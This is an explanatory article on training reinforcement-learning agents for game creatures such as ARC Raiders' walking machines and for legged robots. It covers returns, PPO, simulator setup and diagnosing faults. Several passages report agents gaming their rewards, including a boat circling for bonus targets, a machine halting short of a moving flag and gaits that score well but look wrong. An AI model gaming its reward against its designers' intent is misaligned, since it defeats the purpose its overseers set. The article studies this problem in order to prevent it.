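# Reward hacking and practical training difficulties of reinforcement learning agents in games and robotics

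## How reinforcement learning trains an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a number called a reward that scores the result, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. No one has to show it the right action. Engineers use the method to train some characters in commercial games and the controllers of many walking robots.

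The *agent* is the program that observes, acts and learns. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on, which may be a game, a physical setting or a *simulator*, which is a program that computes how a robot's body and surroundings would move. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each action. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) count even a robot's motors, joints and sensors as part of the environment, because the agent cannot change them at will. They place the calculation of the reward outside the agent for the same reason.

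### One step of a walking robot

The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, a practice environment for learning algorithms, simulates a two-legged torso that can move forwards, backwards, up and down but not sideways. Six motorised joints drive the legs. Each step of the loop covers 0.008 seconds of simulated time.

The step begins with an *observation* of 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the six joints, and nine velocities. The agent feeds these to its *policy*, the rule that turns an observation into an action. The policy here is a neural network whose adjustable weights determine the action, though in a toy problem it can be a table with a row for every situation. The *action* is six numbers between −1 and 1, one torque for each joint. During training the policy usually produces probabilities and draws the action from them, so the same observation leads to somewhat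 different torques each time. This variation is a simple form of *exploration*, which means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know.

The simulator applies the torques, computes the new posture, and returns the next observation and a reward. In Walker2D the reward is 1 for staying upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus 0.001 times the sum of the squared torques. If the robot moves 8 millimetres forward and every torque has a size of 0.5, the speed is 1 metre per second, the penalty is 0.0015, and the reward is 1.9985. The loop then repeats from the new observation.

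It continues until the *episode* ends. An episode is one attempt, from a reset to an end condition. Walker2D ends the episode when the torso drops below 0.8 metres, rises above 2 metres or tilts by more than one radian (about 57 degrees), and otherwise after 1,000 steps (eight seconds). The simulator then puts the robot back on its feet with a small random disturbance. This reward includes no separate penalty for falling, but an agent that falls loses everything it would have collected in the rest of the episode.

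### Return, discount and value

A single reward is a poor guide to action, since a lunge that scores well now may put the robot on the ground half a second later. The training algorithm therefore tries to raise the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, in which later rewards count for less:

G₀ = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

R₁ is the reward after the first action, R₂ the reward after the second, and so on to the end of the episode. The *discount factor* γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. When it is 0, only the next reward counts, and when it is 1, all rewards in the episode count equally.

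*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the chapter of Sutton and Barto's book that sets out these definitions, includes a short exercise with γ = 0.5 and the rewards −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2. It is easiest to work backwards, because the return at any moment equals the next reward plus γ times the return after it:

- before the last reward, the return is 2;
- one step earlier, it is 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4;
- one step earlier, it is 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8;
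- one step earlier, it is 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6;
- at the start, it is −1 + 0.5 × 6 = 2.

The first action brought a loss, but the return from it is still positive. An agent with γ = 0 would have avoided that action.

Practical discount factors are usually much closer to 1. Murphy (2024) calculates in the survey *Reinforcement Learning* that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which gives the agent a mild incentive to hurry. Murphy also gives the rule that an agent looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Those 100 steps last 0.8 seconds in Walker2D but 2.5 seconds on a robot that makes 40 decisions a second, so copying a discount factor from one project to another can unintentionally change how far ahead in time the agent plans.

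The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state if it keeps following its current policy. A *value function* assigns a value to every state. In Sutton and Barto's example, an agent wanders at random over a grid of 25 squares, with γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 1 for bumping into the edge. One square gives a reward of 10 and then moves the agent to a place beside the edge. Its value is 8.8, less than the reward, because bumps are likely to follow. Another square gives a reward of 5 and moves the agent to a place where bumps are less likely, and its value is 5.3.

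### How the policy improves

Training alternates between collecting experience and updating the policy. Many algorithms for robots and games update the policy by *policy gradient*. The algorithm uses the collected experience to estimate which small change in the network's weights would raise the expected return, then makes that change. Actions become more probable if they led to more return than usual and less probable if they led to less.

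"More than usual" needs a standard of comparison, and providing one is the main use of the value function in training. If the robot was already walking well, a high return is little evidence about the effect of the last torque it applied. Murphy describes how a second network, the critic, learns to predict the return, so that the update can depend on the difference between the predicted and actual return. Without such a baseline, the estimates are very noisy and learning is slow. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC), which recur in work on games and robots, both use a learned critic. PPO learns only from fresh experience, whereas SAC also reuses stored experience.

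Each update is small but can use a great deal of experience. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal. In their reference run, 20,000 simulated copies of the robot each took 50 steps before every update, a total of one million steps. At 0.02 seconds a step, each update used about five and a half hours of robot time. A single physical robot would have to walk continuously for 347 days to gather enough experience for the run's 1,500 updates. Even with the smallest batch in their comparison, 49,152 steps, the same number of updates would take 17 days of walking.

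This arithmetic is the main reason most training takes place in a simulator. Rudin and colleagues ran the copies in parallel on one graphics processor and obtained a policy for flat ground in under four minutes and one for uneven ground in about twenty. Early policies do little except fall, but falling doesn't damage a simulated robot, and no one has to spend time resetting it. A game character trains in the game itself, but a robot's simulator only approximates the real world, so a policy that walks well in simulation may fail on the hardware. Engineers call the difference between simulation and reality the *sim-to-real gap*. To prepare the policy for this gap, Rudin and colleagues varied the friction of the ground, added noise to the observations and pushed the simulated robots at intervals. They then ran the trained policy on the real ANYmal.

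### What the designer supplies

The designer of a training run describes the task to the algorithm only through what the agent observes, what it can do, and what it is rewarded for. The task's name, the robot's purpose and the designer's idea of a natural gait have no effect unless they change one of these or the environment.

Even among walking robots, policies differ considerably in what they observe and output. Walker2D's policy sets torques directly. The policy in *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reads joint sensors, a motion sensor and motor currents. It outputs desired positions for 12 leg joints 40 times a second, and a simple feedback controller running at 1,000 cycles a second converts them into torques. ANYmal's policy also receives 108 measurements of the height of the ground around the robot. A policy without such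 measurements cannot prepare for a stair before a foot touches it, however long it trains. Walker2D's observations leave out the robot's position along the track by default, so its policy cannot learn to behave differently at the tenth metre than at the first.

The reward needs the most care, because it is the only one of the three that ranks one behaviour above another. Sutton and Barto advise that it should express what the designer wants achieved and leave the method to the agent. They note that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take pieces and lose the game. Omissions can do as much harm. In one of their exercises, a designer gives a maze robot a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discount, and finds that its escapes do not improve. Escaping after ten steps earns the same return as escaping after ten thousand. A reward of −1 for every step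 in the maze, or a discount factor below 1, would give quicker escapes a higher return.

Designers can seldom measure exactly what they want, so they reward a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in such as forward speed for good walking. *Reward hacking*, or *specification gaming*, occurs when an agent gets a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's intention. For example, a boat-racing agent circled to hit bonus targets and never finished the course. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute the problem to the task description and not to the learning algorithm, which optimised as it should.

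### Three faults that look alike

Suppose that after a long run the Walker2D robot stands motionless until the time limit. At least three explanations fit.

The reward may favour standing over walking. If the designer had set the weight on the torque penalty to 1 instead of 0.001, the walk described earlier would earn 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 per step, while a robot that stood almost without effort would earn close to 1. A robot that learned to stand would then be maximising the reward correctly, and the fault would lie in how the designer wrote the reward.

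The agent may instead get stuck in a *local optimum*, where no small change to its behaviour improves the score but a very different behaviour would. Under the original reward, standing earns about 1,000 over a full episode and walking at 1 metre per second earns about 2,000. But a robot learning to walk from a stand first leans and stumbles, and if it falls after 100 steps it earns far less than if it had never moved. Each update therefore pushes the policy back towards standing. Murphy notes that policy-gradient methods provably converge for many kinds of policy, but only to a local optimum.

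Or the agent has simply not learned yet, and more experience of the same kind would set it walking.

When an agent misbehaves, changing the reward is wasted effort if the reward was sound, and more training only strengthens the unwanted behaviour if the reward was faulty. Watching the robot does not show which problem it has, but it helps to check how the *wanted* behaviour would score under the reward as written. Jueng (2026) demonstrates this test in *Q-Learning Lab*, a paper on teaching reinforcement learning, using a five-by-five grid small enough to solve exactly. The agent starts in one corner, and the goal is in the opposite corner, eight steps away. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, each ordinary step carries a penalty of 0.1, and entering either of two pits ends the episode with a penalty of 10. When Jueng changed the pit penalty to a reward of 5, the agent learned to walk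 into a pit in all ten training runs.

The reward function still favoured the goal, although the agent's behaviour suggests a badly designed reward. With Jueng's discount factor of 0.95, the return from the start is 6.38 by the best route to the goal and about 4.0 by the shortest route to a pit, four steps away. The agent went to the pit because it found that nearer reward first and explored too little beyond it. When Jueng raised the pit's reward to +20, the optimal policy also went to the pit, so the reward function was at fault. The optimal policy switches from the goal to the pit at a pit reward of roughly 7.8, but the agent behaves the same way above and below that value.

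No one can compute the best policy for a walking robot in this way. A designer can still run a hand-written controller, or a policy from another training run, as a demonstration and add up its rewards. If the demonstration behaves as intended and outscores the agent, the fault is in the search, which missed a better policy. If the agent outscores the demonstration, that is strong evidence that the reward is flawed when the demonstration is good, but weak evidence when it is clumsy.

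To tell a local optimum from unfinished learning, engineers mostly look at whether performance is still rising. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, turned this and two related signs into automatic checks for grid puzzles in which an agent must, for example, fetch a key and open a door:

- average reward above 0.5 with success in fewer than 20% of episodes suggests that the agent collects intermediate rewards without finishing the task;
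- average reward below 0.1 with success below 10% suggests that the rewards give too little guidance;
- a success rate that has improved by less than 5% over the test period, after more than 1,000 episodes, suggests a local optimum.

Wang and colleagues present these checks as rules of thumb and say that a mismatch between reward and success does not prove reward hacking. Their standard test runs of 500 episodes were too short for the plateau check to operate. The checks also need a clear record of success and failure, which is available for a puzzle but not for walking. The success-based versions raised false alarms on simulated running and hopping robots. A designer using the checks on Walker2D would first have to choose a separate measure of success, such as distance covered without a fall.

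A flat curve can also mislead. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, point out that better optimisation often brings sudden changes in behaviour, so a run that has shown no progress for hours may still change, for better or worse. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a strong algorithm may find a loophole in a slightly wrong reward that a weaker one would miss. A faulty reward can therefore go unnoticed while the agent has learned little, and a designer may see reward hacking only after fixing the poor exploration.

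Besides these three faults, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists errors in the simulator, the observations, the available actions and the evaluation itself. When several explanations remain, a practical approach is to change one thing and predict the result beforehand. *FARL* (2026), which describes an automated system for designing training runs, gives the example of a robot that touches an object but seldom moves it to the target. If the robot is rewarded for approaching the object but not for keeping hold of it, a new reward should lengthen the contact. If the observations make the target's position hard to learn, new observations should produce more movement towards the target. If the predicted change does not occur, that is evidence against the explanation only for the algorithm and amount of training that the designer tried.

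## Deciding whether to use reinforcement learning

A designer who programs a behaviour directly doesn't have to design a reward or train an agent, and has far less to diagnose when something goes wrong. Reinforcement learning is therefore worth the extra work mainly where direct methods fail, and those methods can handle many tasks in both games and robotics.

### The alternatives

The simplest common way to control a game character is a *finite state machine*. For a guard, a programmer might list the states patrol, chase and search, then write the conditions for switching between them. A small machine is easy to read and debug, but each new state may need transitions to and from all the others, so doubling the number of states from five to ten raises the number of possible transitions from 20 to 90.

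A *behaviour tree* arranges conditions and actions in a hierarchy that the game checks from the top many times a second. The first branch of a guard's tree might be to attack a visible player, the second to investigate a noise and the last to patrol. The game runs the first branch whose condition holds, so a designer can insert a new branch without rewriting the rest. In *goal-oriented planning*, the programmer describes what each action requires and what it changes, and the game searches for a sequence that reaches a goal. A guard with an empty gun might fetch ammunition, reload and attack, although no one wrote that sequence. The guard's behaviour is more varied, but the designer has less control over it.

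These methods choose what a character should do and usually leave the movement to another system. *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in the shooter Battlefield 6. The behaviour tree picks a destination, and a pathfinding algorithm plans a route across a *navigation mesh*, a map of the surfaces characters can walk on. Characters moved rigidly and with little regard for their surroundings, so the developers tried reinforcement learning for movement alone.

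In robotics, the main alternative is *model-based control*. Engineers write equations for the robot's motion, and a computer uses them to work out which forces to apply. In one version, model predictive control, the computer predicts the results of possible action sequences over a short period, applies the first action of the best one, and repeats. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) cites simulated robots that Tassa and colleagues controlled this way in 2012, in near real time and without training. Irpan, then a robotics researcher at Google Brain, thought their movements compared well with running gaits that had taken 6,400 processor-hours of reinforcement learning in 2017. But Tassa's controller had a perfect model because it could plan with the simulator itself, while the equations for a physical robot are only approximate, especially when a foot lands or slips.

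*Imitation learning* trains a policy to copy demonstrations by a person, such as an animator, or by an existing controller. In its simplest form, a network learns to predict the demonstrator's action from each observation, so no one has to write a reward. The method works best when the demonstrations cover most of the situations the agent will meet, because a small error can take the agent into an unfamiliar one, where its next action is likely to be worse. Imitation learning also needs a demonstrator, and while a person can play a game character or guide a robot arm by hand, they can't demonstrate the joint torques of a six-legged machine.

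### What favours reinforcement learning

The case for reinforcement learning is clearest in tasks that involve balance and contact. The right torque for a leg depends on the machine's posture, its momentum and the grip of every foot, and a small push changes all of them. In *The Evolution of ARC Raiders EP3*, a documentary with interviews filmed in 2024, a developer recalls throwing boxes of about 100 kilograms at a walking machine. The boxes could be any weight and come from any direction, so an animator would have needed to create endless reactions. Most games play one of a small set of animations, which may not fit the impact.

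Reinforcement learning suits walking because walking is easier to score than to program. A few lines of code can measure whether a machine stays upright and moves at the right speed, but the torques that achieve this are hard to specify. The method loses this advantage when the desired quality, such as menace, is hard to measure, or when the designer already knows the exact movement. If a game enemy must raise an arm for one second before striking, an animator should create the movement.

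### ARC Raiders

ARC Raiders, released by Embark Studios in October 2025, is a multiplayer shooter in which players fight one another and machines called ARC. Some machines fly and others walk on four or six legs. At the Game Developers Conference in March 2026, Embark's machine-learning research lead, Singh-Blom, described how the walking machines work. The talk's abstract, *Learning to Move* (Singh-Blom, 2026), presents a combination of animation, reinforcement learning and physics-based control. Singh-Blom gives the reasons for this combination in an 80 Level interview, *Inside the Magic of Machine Learning That Powers Enemy AI*.

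Embark wanted physical accidents to be part of the game. A shotgun blast might throw an enemy into a wall, for example, and the impact would do extra damage. In a conventional game, an animation determines where a walking enemy is, and a collision can't knock it off course. A physically simulated enemy has to keep its own balance, as a walking robot does. Embark had hoped for boss fights in the style of Dark Souls, where players learn an enemy's fixed sequence of attacks, but with physical simulation, a slope or a stray grenade broke any such sequence.

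The studio uses learning only for legged locomotion. Its drones fly with conventional controllers like those of real drones. Behaviour trees and similar hand-written systems determine where a machine goes and what it does there, while the learned policy controls foot placement and some small route choices. For example, if a box is in the way, the behaviour tree may command the machine to move forward, and the policy determines whether it climbs over the box or walks around it.

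Reinforcement learning was not the only way to make a large machine walk, although Singh-Blom told 80 Level that the team had found no other method that worked for legged machines. By the time of the 2024 interviews, Embark had just built a prototype of a large enemy with *procedural animation*, in which code computes the poses, and a developer called it much simpler to produce. Designers could tell the enemy where to stop and where to put a leg, though the work occupied a couple of animators full time for six months. Reinforcement learning was particularly good at coping with blows, slopes and lost limbs that no one had animated.

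In the same interviews, developers explain why Embark did not extend learning to attacks. The learned controllers were bad at precise, clearly signalled movements, and to adjust one detail of a finished policy, developers had to change the training conditions, retrain and test again. One recalls taking three months to deliver a stomping attack, by which time the designers had worked around its absence. Embark later trained separate policies for behaviours such as patrol, assault and melee, which designers could combine without a new training run each time.

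#### Perception and assisting forces

A game creature can't always use a robot's sensors. Cameras would require the game's server to render images for every machine, which Embark considered too expensive. The early machines used a grid that measured the height of the ground from above. The grid worked outdoors, but the machines couldn't navigate inside buildings until the team improved it. The newer system uses *point clouds*, sets of points on nearby surfaces. According to *The Evolution of ARC Raiders EP3*, gathering observations took more computing time than running the policy, because detecting the surroundings could take thousands of geometric checks.

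In other ways the game is more forgiving than reality. ConsolePCGaming's *Arc Raiders’ enemies quietly cheat physics with an under-the-hood “magic” aid*, a second-hand report of the conference talk, describes a "magic torque" that pushes a machine in ways its own joints could not. A Leaper or Bastion that has lost several legs can use it to keep chasing players. The reward penalizes this help, so the policy learns to use it sparingly. XboxDynasty's *ARC Raiders* reports Singh-Blom's justification that the cause of a movement doesn't matter if it looks right to the player. A policy that relied on such forces would fail on a physical robot.

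#### Why Embark nearly dropped the system

Embark almost cut the learned locomotion several times because the animation was not good enough. Part of the problem was that the largest machines needed enormous joint forces to support their weight. These forces made their legs stiff and bouncy, but with weaker joints the machines tripped or collapsed. Training also produced gaits that scored well but looked wrong. One machine lifted all but two of its legs because it moved faster that way. Another drove a foot into the ground faster than the server could correct the overlap, then used the resulting force to bounce.

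In another experiment, the developers wanted an agent to reach a flag, which moved away whenever the agent touched it. They gave the agent more reward the closer it was to the flag. The agent learned to stop just short of the flag, because standing there earned a high reward at every step, while touching it meant a long walk at lower reward.

The project survived because the game's designers valued the unplanned encounters, and because a method called *adversarial motion priors* improved the animation. This method adds a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish short stretches of the policy's movement from reference animation. The policy receives extra reward when the discriminator classifies its movement as reference animation. As the policy improves, the discriminator learns to detect subtler differences, which raises the standard for the policy. A separate task reward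 encourages the machine to reach its destination. Because the policy does not have to replay a clip at a fixed time, it can recover from a push and still move in roughly the animator's style.

Singh-Blom says this was when the team became confident about keeping the system. The studio was judging its own animation without a measured comparison, but its decision to ship gives that judgement some weight. The work had taken five to ten people several years.

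### What "adaptive" means

After the release, some players thought the machines were studying them and had learned to search popular hiding places and find better angles of attack, according to PC Gamer's *Congrats, you played yourself, Arc Raiders' machines aren't actually learning*. Virgil Watkins, the game's design director, told the magazine that machine learning only taught the machines to walk and navigate. Developers had written the attacks and other behaviour by hand.

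The confusion comes partly from the word "adaptive". A trained policy can respond differently to every slope, blow or missing leg without any change to its network, because its observations change. To learn from players, the game would have to keep updating the network's weights with new experience, which is called *online learning*. Singh-Blom told 80 Level that Embark does not do this. The policy is frozen, meaning training has ended and the weights no longer change, so a Leaper that fails to reach a player a hundred times is no better at it on the next attempt.

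Embark's publicity did not make this distinction clear. The documentary's announcement, Embark Studios' *The Evolution of ARC Raiders EP3* (2025), promised to show how developers used machine learning to simulate "real intelligence and tactical thinking". Players who noticed the machines improving over several months could still have been right, because developers revise them between updates. FRVR's *Embark says Arc Raiders’ robots don’t learn “on player data”* (2026) relays an example from a GamesRadar interview, in which developers saw streamers hiding in a tunnel that the Leaper could not navigate, then improved its detection and route-finding until the tunnel was no longer safe.

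When such a change involves the learned policy, developers build a training scenario that encourages the new behaviour and vary where objects are placed in it. Singh-Blom prefers this to training on recorded play because a policy that had seen only the existing levels might fail when a designer moved something.

### How game creatures differ from robots

*ARC-RL* (Romeo and Bagdanov, 2026) describes four simulated machines inspired by ARC Raiders, but does not claim to reproduce Embark's methods. Most training environments for walking copy commercial robots, with their familiar proportions and number of legs. A game creature may have no physical counterpart, so there may be no existing gait to copy. It must also look convincing to the player in every frame, whereas a robot's gait can look odd if it is stable, safe and efficient.

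Their reward has ten terms, with weights and settings that vary by machine. The speed term is

r = w × max(0, 1 − |v − v\*| / σ)

where v is the forward speed, v\* the target speed, σ the permitted deviation and w the weight. A machine at the target speed earns the full w, and one that is half of σ too fast or too slow earns half. In Walker2D, by contrast, running faster always adds to the speed reward, which can encourage a frantic gait.

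Two further reward terms, a bonus and a penalty, specify the rhythm of the steps. A clock determines which feet should be on the ground at each moment. If a six-legged robot has two feet in the wrong state, it receives two-thirds of the gait bonus and a penalty for each wrong foot. Another term keeps the joints close to a posture chosen by the designer. Without it, policies often matched the rhythm with splayed legs or inverted knees.

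For comparison, Romeo and Bagdanov wrote each machine a controller that moves its legs in a fixed rhythm. They then trained policies with SAC and two related algorithms for one million steps, using five random seeds for each. All three achieved a higher return than the hand-written controller on every machine. In their frames of the Leaper, however, the SAC policy walks sideways, another pitches the body forward, and the third overreaches with the front legs.

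These policies outscored the demonstration but moved worse, so the reward probably misses part of what makes movement good. The penalty on body rotation deliberately excludes turning, and no term directly scores which way the machine faces, which may explain the sideways walk. Policies trained with recordings of the hand-written controller as well reached higher returns and looked closer to the intended gait, although one still had stiff rear legs. The visual comparison covers a single sequence, and the machines only walked forward on flat ground, where the hand-written controller already worked. The result supports combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning when style matters, but it does not show that a creature on flat ground needs learning.

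### Irpan's case against deep reinforcement learning

In 2018, Irpan wrote that he told people reinforcement learning could not solve their problem, and that he thought this was right at least 70% of the time. His essay is about deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy or value function is a neural network. Tessler replied in 2020, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, that researchers had tackled most of the problems Irpan raised. Later evidence supports Tessler on some of them.

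Irpan's first complaint was how much experience reinforcement learning requires. A leading algorithm needed 18 million frames, about 83 hours of play, to reach human-level performance on a typical Atari game that people pick up in minutes. Simulators can now generate experience much faster. *MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) reports training robot policies in minutes on one graphics processor. But faster simulation does not reduce the amount of experience an algorithm needs. Rudin and colleagues' reference run for ANYmal used 1.5 billion steps, while the simpler simulated robots Irpan complained about needed between 100,000 and 10 million. Algorithms that reuse experience need less, as the million-step runs in ARC-RL show. Without a fast simulator, Irpan's objection still largely applies.

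He also argued that specialised methods usually performed better. At the time, Boston Dynamics, the best-known maker of walking robots, relied mainly on classical control. This argument has weakened most for legged locomotion. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a controller for ANYmal that researchers trained in simulation and ran on the real robot, and *MuJoCo Playground* reports walking policies on one four-legged and three humanoid robots. These results establish that learning works on such machines, but not that it beats the best model-based controller. Embark still prefers conventional control for its drones.

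Writing a reward remains difficult. Irpan describes a colleague's agent that learned to leave a room as quickly as possible, because leaving ended the episode and staying usually brought negative rewards. Tessler points to methods that learn a reward from people's preferences, and adversarial motion priors derive part of the reward from animation. Both reduce how much a designer has to specify by hand, but neither would automatically have corrected Embark's flag reward, because the fault was in the task itself.

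Irpan considered local optima much more common than reward hacking. In his example, a simulated runner learned to slide along on its back because it discovered how to flip over before it discovered how to run. The problem persists, but it can depend on the algorithm. *PPO vs. SAC* (2026) compared the two algorithms on a simulated space robot whose two arms had to reach targets without colliding. PPO tended to loiter where it could collect intermediate rewards, and averaged 7.4% success against 78.6% for SAC. Training PPO for 12.5 times as long did not stop the loitering, nor did changing the reward design or using SAC's discount factor. These results show that more training may not fix the problem, though one simulated task is not enough to rank the algorithms in general.

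His fifth point was that policies often fail in conditions they weren't trained for. For example, agents that had learned laser tag against one partner played badly against an opponent from another training run. Both Embark and Rudin's team relied on varied training, which has helped considerably but prepares a policy only for the kinds of variation included. In the space-robot comparison, SAC kept most of its performance on unfamiliar targets near the edge of the workspace, while PPO lost most of its already low performance.

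Training was also unreliable. Three of Irpan's ten runs on a simple pendulum failed, although only the random seed differed. Tessler argued in 2020 that newer algorithms and large-scale parallel training found good solutions consistently. On the space robot, SAC reached the success threshold in all five runs, which fits that view, but PPO reached it in none. In Tessler's own tests, a discount factor of 0.99 suited one simulated robot but was too low for another. Reliability has improved for well-studied combinations of task, algorithm and settings, but a new project can't assume that its combination is one of them.

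Finally, Irpan struggled to find practical uses for reinforcement learning, and named only two projects at Google as his best examples. Practical uses now include ARC Raiders, the racing opponent Gran Turismo Sophy and many walking robots. These fit the conditions he thought made success likely, especially plentiful simulated experience and a problem simplified enough to be manageable.

### Questions that settle the choice

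- **Can someone write the behaviour directly?** If a behaviour tree, an animation or a conventional controller handles the cases that matter, use it.
- **Can someone demonstrate it?** If demonstrations cover most situations, try imitation first. If they cover only the style, combine them with reinforcement learning.
- **Can the agent practise millions of times, cheaply and safely?** Without a fast simulator or a game that runs without graphics, the training may be impractical.
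- **Can a program score the result?** Write down a lazy or ugly way to earn the reward. If it would outscore the intended behaviour, the task isn't ready for training.
- **How often will designers want exact changes?** Frequent requests for precise timing or poses favour hand-written behaviour, because each change to a policy may require retraining.
- **Can learning handle just the hard part?** A policy that only walks is easier to train, test and replace than one that also chooses targets and attacks.

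## Setting up the simulator and the learning algorithm

The designer must first decide how often the agent acts, what it observes, what its actions control, when an episode ends and how many copies of the environment run at once. Mistakes in these choices limit every later run, however good the reward is. The designer then chooses an algorithm, based largely on how fast the simulator or game produces experience.

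### The environment

#### Control frequency

Many walking robots choose an action 50 times a second, while the simulator computes their motion in shorter time steps. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) trained a controller for the four-legged Unitree Go1 with ten physics steps per action. Game characters can often act less frequently. In *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) trained the goalkeeper in EA SPORTS FC 25 to choose where to stand once every five frames.

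If the control frequency is too low, a robot keeps carrying out an outdated command while it tips over. It falls after pushes it should survive, and further training doesn't help. If the frequency is too high, a single action has almost no effect, and the random variations in successive actions cancel out, so the robot trembles on the spot and the reward barely changes. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counters this by holding each random variation for several steps, usually a few but occasionally many. On four simulated hand and humanoid tasks, training without this was slower and reached lower scores.

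Dowdy and Chagas Vaz trained their policy at 50 actions a second, then found that the real robot looked more agile and stable when the policy ran at 100. They judged this by eye and did not compare frequencies in training, so their result does not show that training at 100 is better.

#### Observations

The goalkeeper receives 110 numbers: 33 about itself, the ball and the goal; 65 about the five opponents nearest the goal; and 12 about four teammates. Adding more players made little difference in early tests. The Go1 policy receives 48 numbers, including the robot's velocities, the direction of gravity, the user's command, the joint positions and the policy's previous action.

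When the observations lack something important, every run levels off at about the same score, and the agent acts the same way in situations that call for different actions. A quick test is to add the missing quantity to the observations in simulation, even if the finished agent could never have it. If the score rises, the original observations lacked information the agent needed.

The scale of the inputs also matters. If one input runs into the thousands and another stays below 0.01, the network at first responds almost entirely to the larger one, and learning is slow or erratic. Sestini and colleagues rescaled every input to between −1 and 1. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz did not scale their inputs and still obtained a working policy, but they note that scaling can help when some inputs are orders of magnitude larger than others.

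The critic, the network that predicts returns, can receive more information than the policy because it is used only during training. Kim and colleagues gave a humanoid's critic the foot contacts and a map of terrain heights, neither of which the policy had. For a game character, the time it takes to compute an observation can determine which observation to use. In its Battlefield 6 experiments, *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* compared 24 lines traced outwards to detect obstacles with a small map built from data already in the game. Agents learned about equally well with either, but the lines took 27 microseconds and the map took 14.

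#### Actions

Policies for walking robots often output small changes to a standing posture:

target joint position = default position + scale × action

An untrained policy produces actions near zero, so the robot starts out roughly standing. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz used an action scale of 0.2. If the scale is too large, the robot falls within a few steps and episodes stay short. If it is too small, the policy's outputs remain at their limits while the robot shuffles, unable to lift its feet.

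SAC is particularly sensitive to these limits. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza et al., 2025) set each joint's limit to the distance between its default position and its mechanical stop, which removed much of the tuning. The paper recommends lifting the limits if the robot can't produce enough torque.

#### Resets and end conditions

Seo and colleagues end an episode when any part of the humanoid except its feet touches the ground. Otherwise, a fallen robot would lie there until the time limit, and much of the training data would come from that time on the ground. But if the rule is too strict, episodes end at the first stumble and the agent never practises recovering.

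The code must also distinguish a fall from a time limit. The robot can earn no more reward after a fall, but it could have kept walking after a time limit, so in that case the algorithm should add the critic's estimate of the reward the robot would have collected. If the code treats both as falls, the critic has to predict a sudden loss of reward that it can't foresee from the observations, and its error stays high even when the robot walks well.

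A less obvious problem arises when all copies of the environment start together. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the algorithm updates the policy after every 24. The first update uses only steps 1 to 24, the next uses steps 25 to 48, and the start of the episode comes around again only after about 42 updates. By then the networks may have forgotten what they learned from it. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Bharthulwar, Tao and Su, 2025) identifies this cycle as a cause of unstable training. A designer can check whether the reward or critic error rises and falls with the same period.

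Their remedy is to advance each copy of the simulator by a different number of steps before training begins, so that every update includes data from all stages of the task. They tested it on a chain of levels, each with one correct action. As episodes grew longer, PPO with synchronised starts got worse, while PPO with staggered starts kept its high score. Early falls also spread the copies across the stages of the task, but often too slowly.

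#### Number of copies

If too few copies of the environment run in parallel, each PPO update has little data, so its estimates are noisy and the reward curve fluctuates. Adding too many copies slows the simulator and, if the amount of data per update is fixed, leaves each copy only a few steps between updates.

Robot projects commonly run between 1,000 and 8,000 copies of the simulator in parallel, while a commercial game may allow only four or five. In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026), training of a simulated four-legged Laikago robot matched the standard setting with about 4,000 copies and surpassed it with about 8,000.

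### How PPO works

PPO, which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, repeats four steps.

1. *Collect.* Every copy runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps. The algorithm records the observations, actions and rewards, along with the probability of each action under that policy.
2. *Estimate advantages.* The *advantage* of an action is how much better it turned out than the critic predicted.
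3. *Update within a limit.* The algorithm shifts the policy towards actions with positive advantages, going over the same data several times, and also trains the critic on it.
4. *Discard.* The algorithm throws the data away, because they describe what happened under a policy that no longer exists, and collects again.

The advantage estimate starts from the error in the critic's prediction over a single step:

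δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward for the action at step t, γ is the discount factor and V(s) is the critic's value for state s. If the critic predicted 100 before the action, the reward was 2 and the critic predicts 101 afterwards, then with γ = 0.99 the error is 2 + 99.99 − 100 = 1.99, and the action did better than expected. The usual method, generalised advantage estimation, adds up the later errors with shrinking weights:

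Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the estimate relies on the critic after a single step, so the critic's errors bias it. At 1, it uses all the rewards that followed, which makes it noisy because those rewards also depend on many other actions. With the common values γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the weights halve about every 11 steps.

The update then maximises the *clipped objective*, averaged over the data:

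L = average of min( ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aₜ )

The ratio ρₜ is the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of that range, where ε is typically 0.2.

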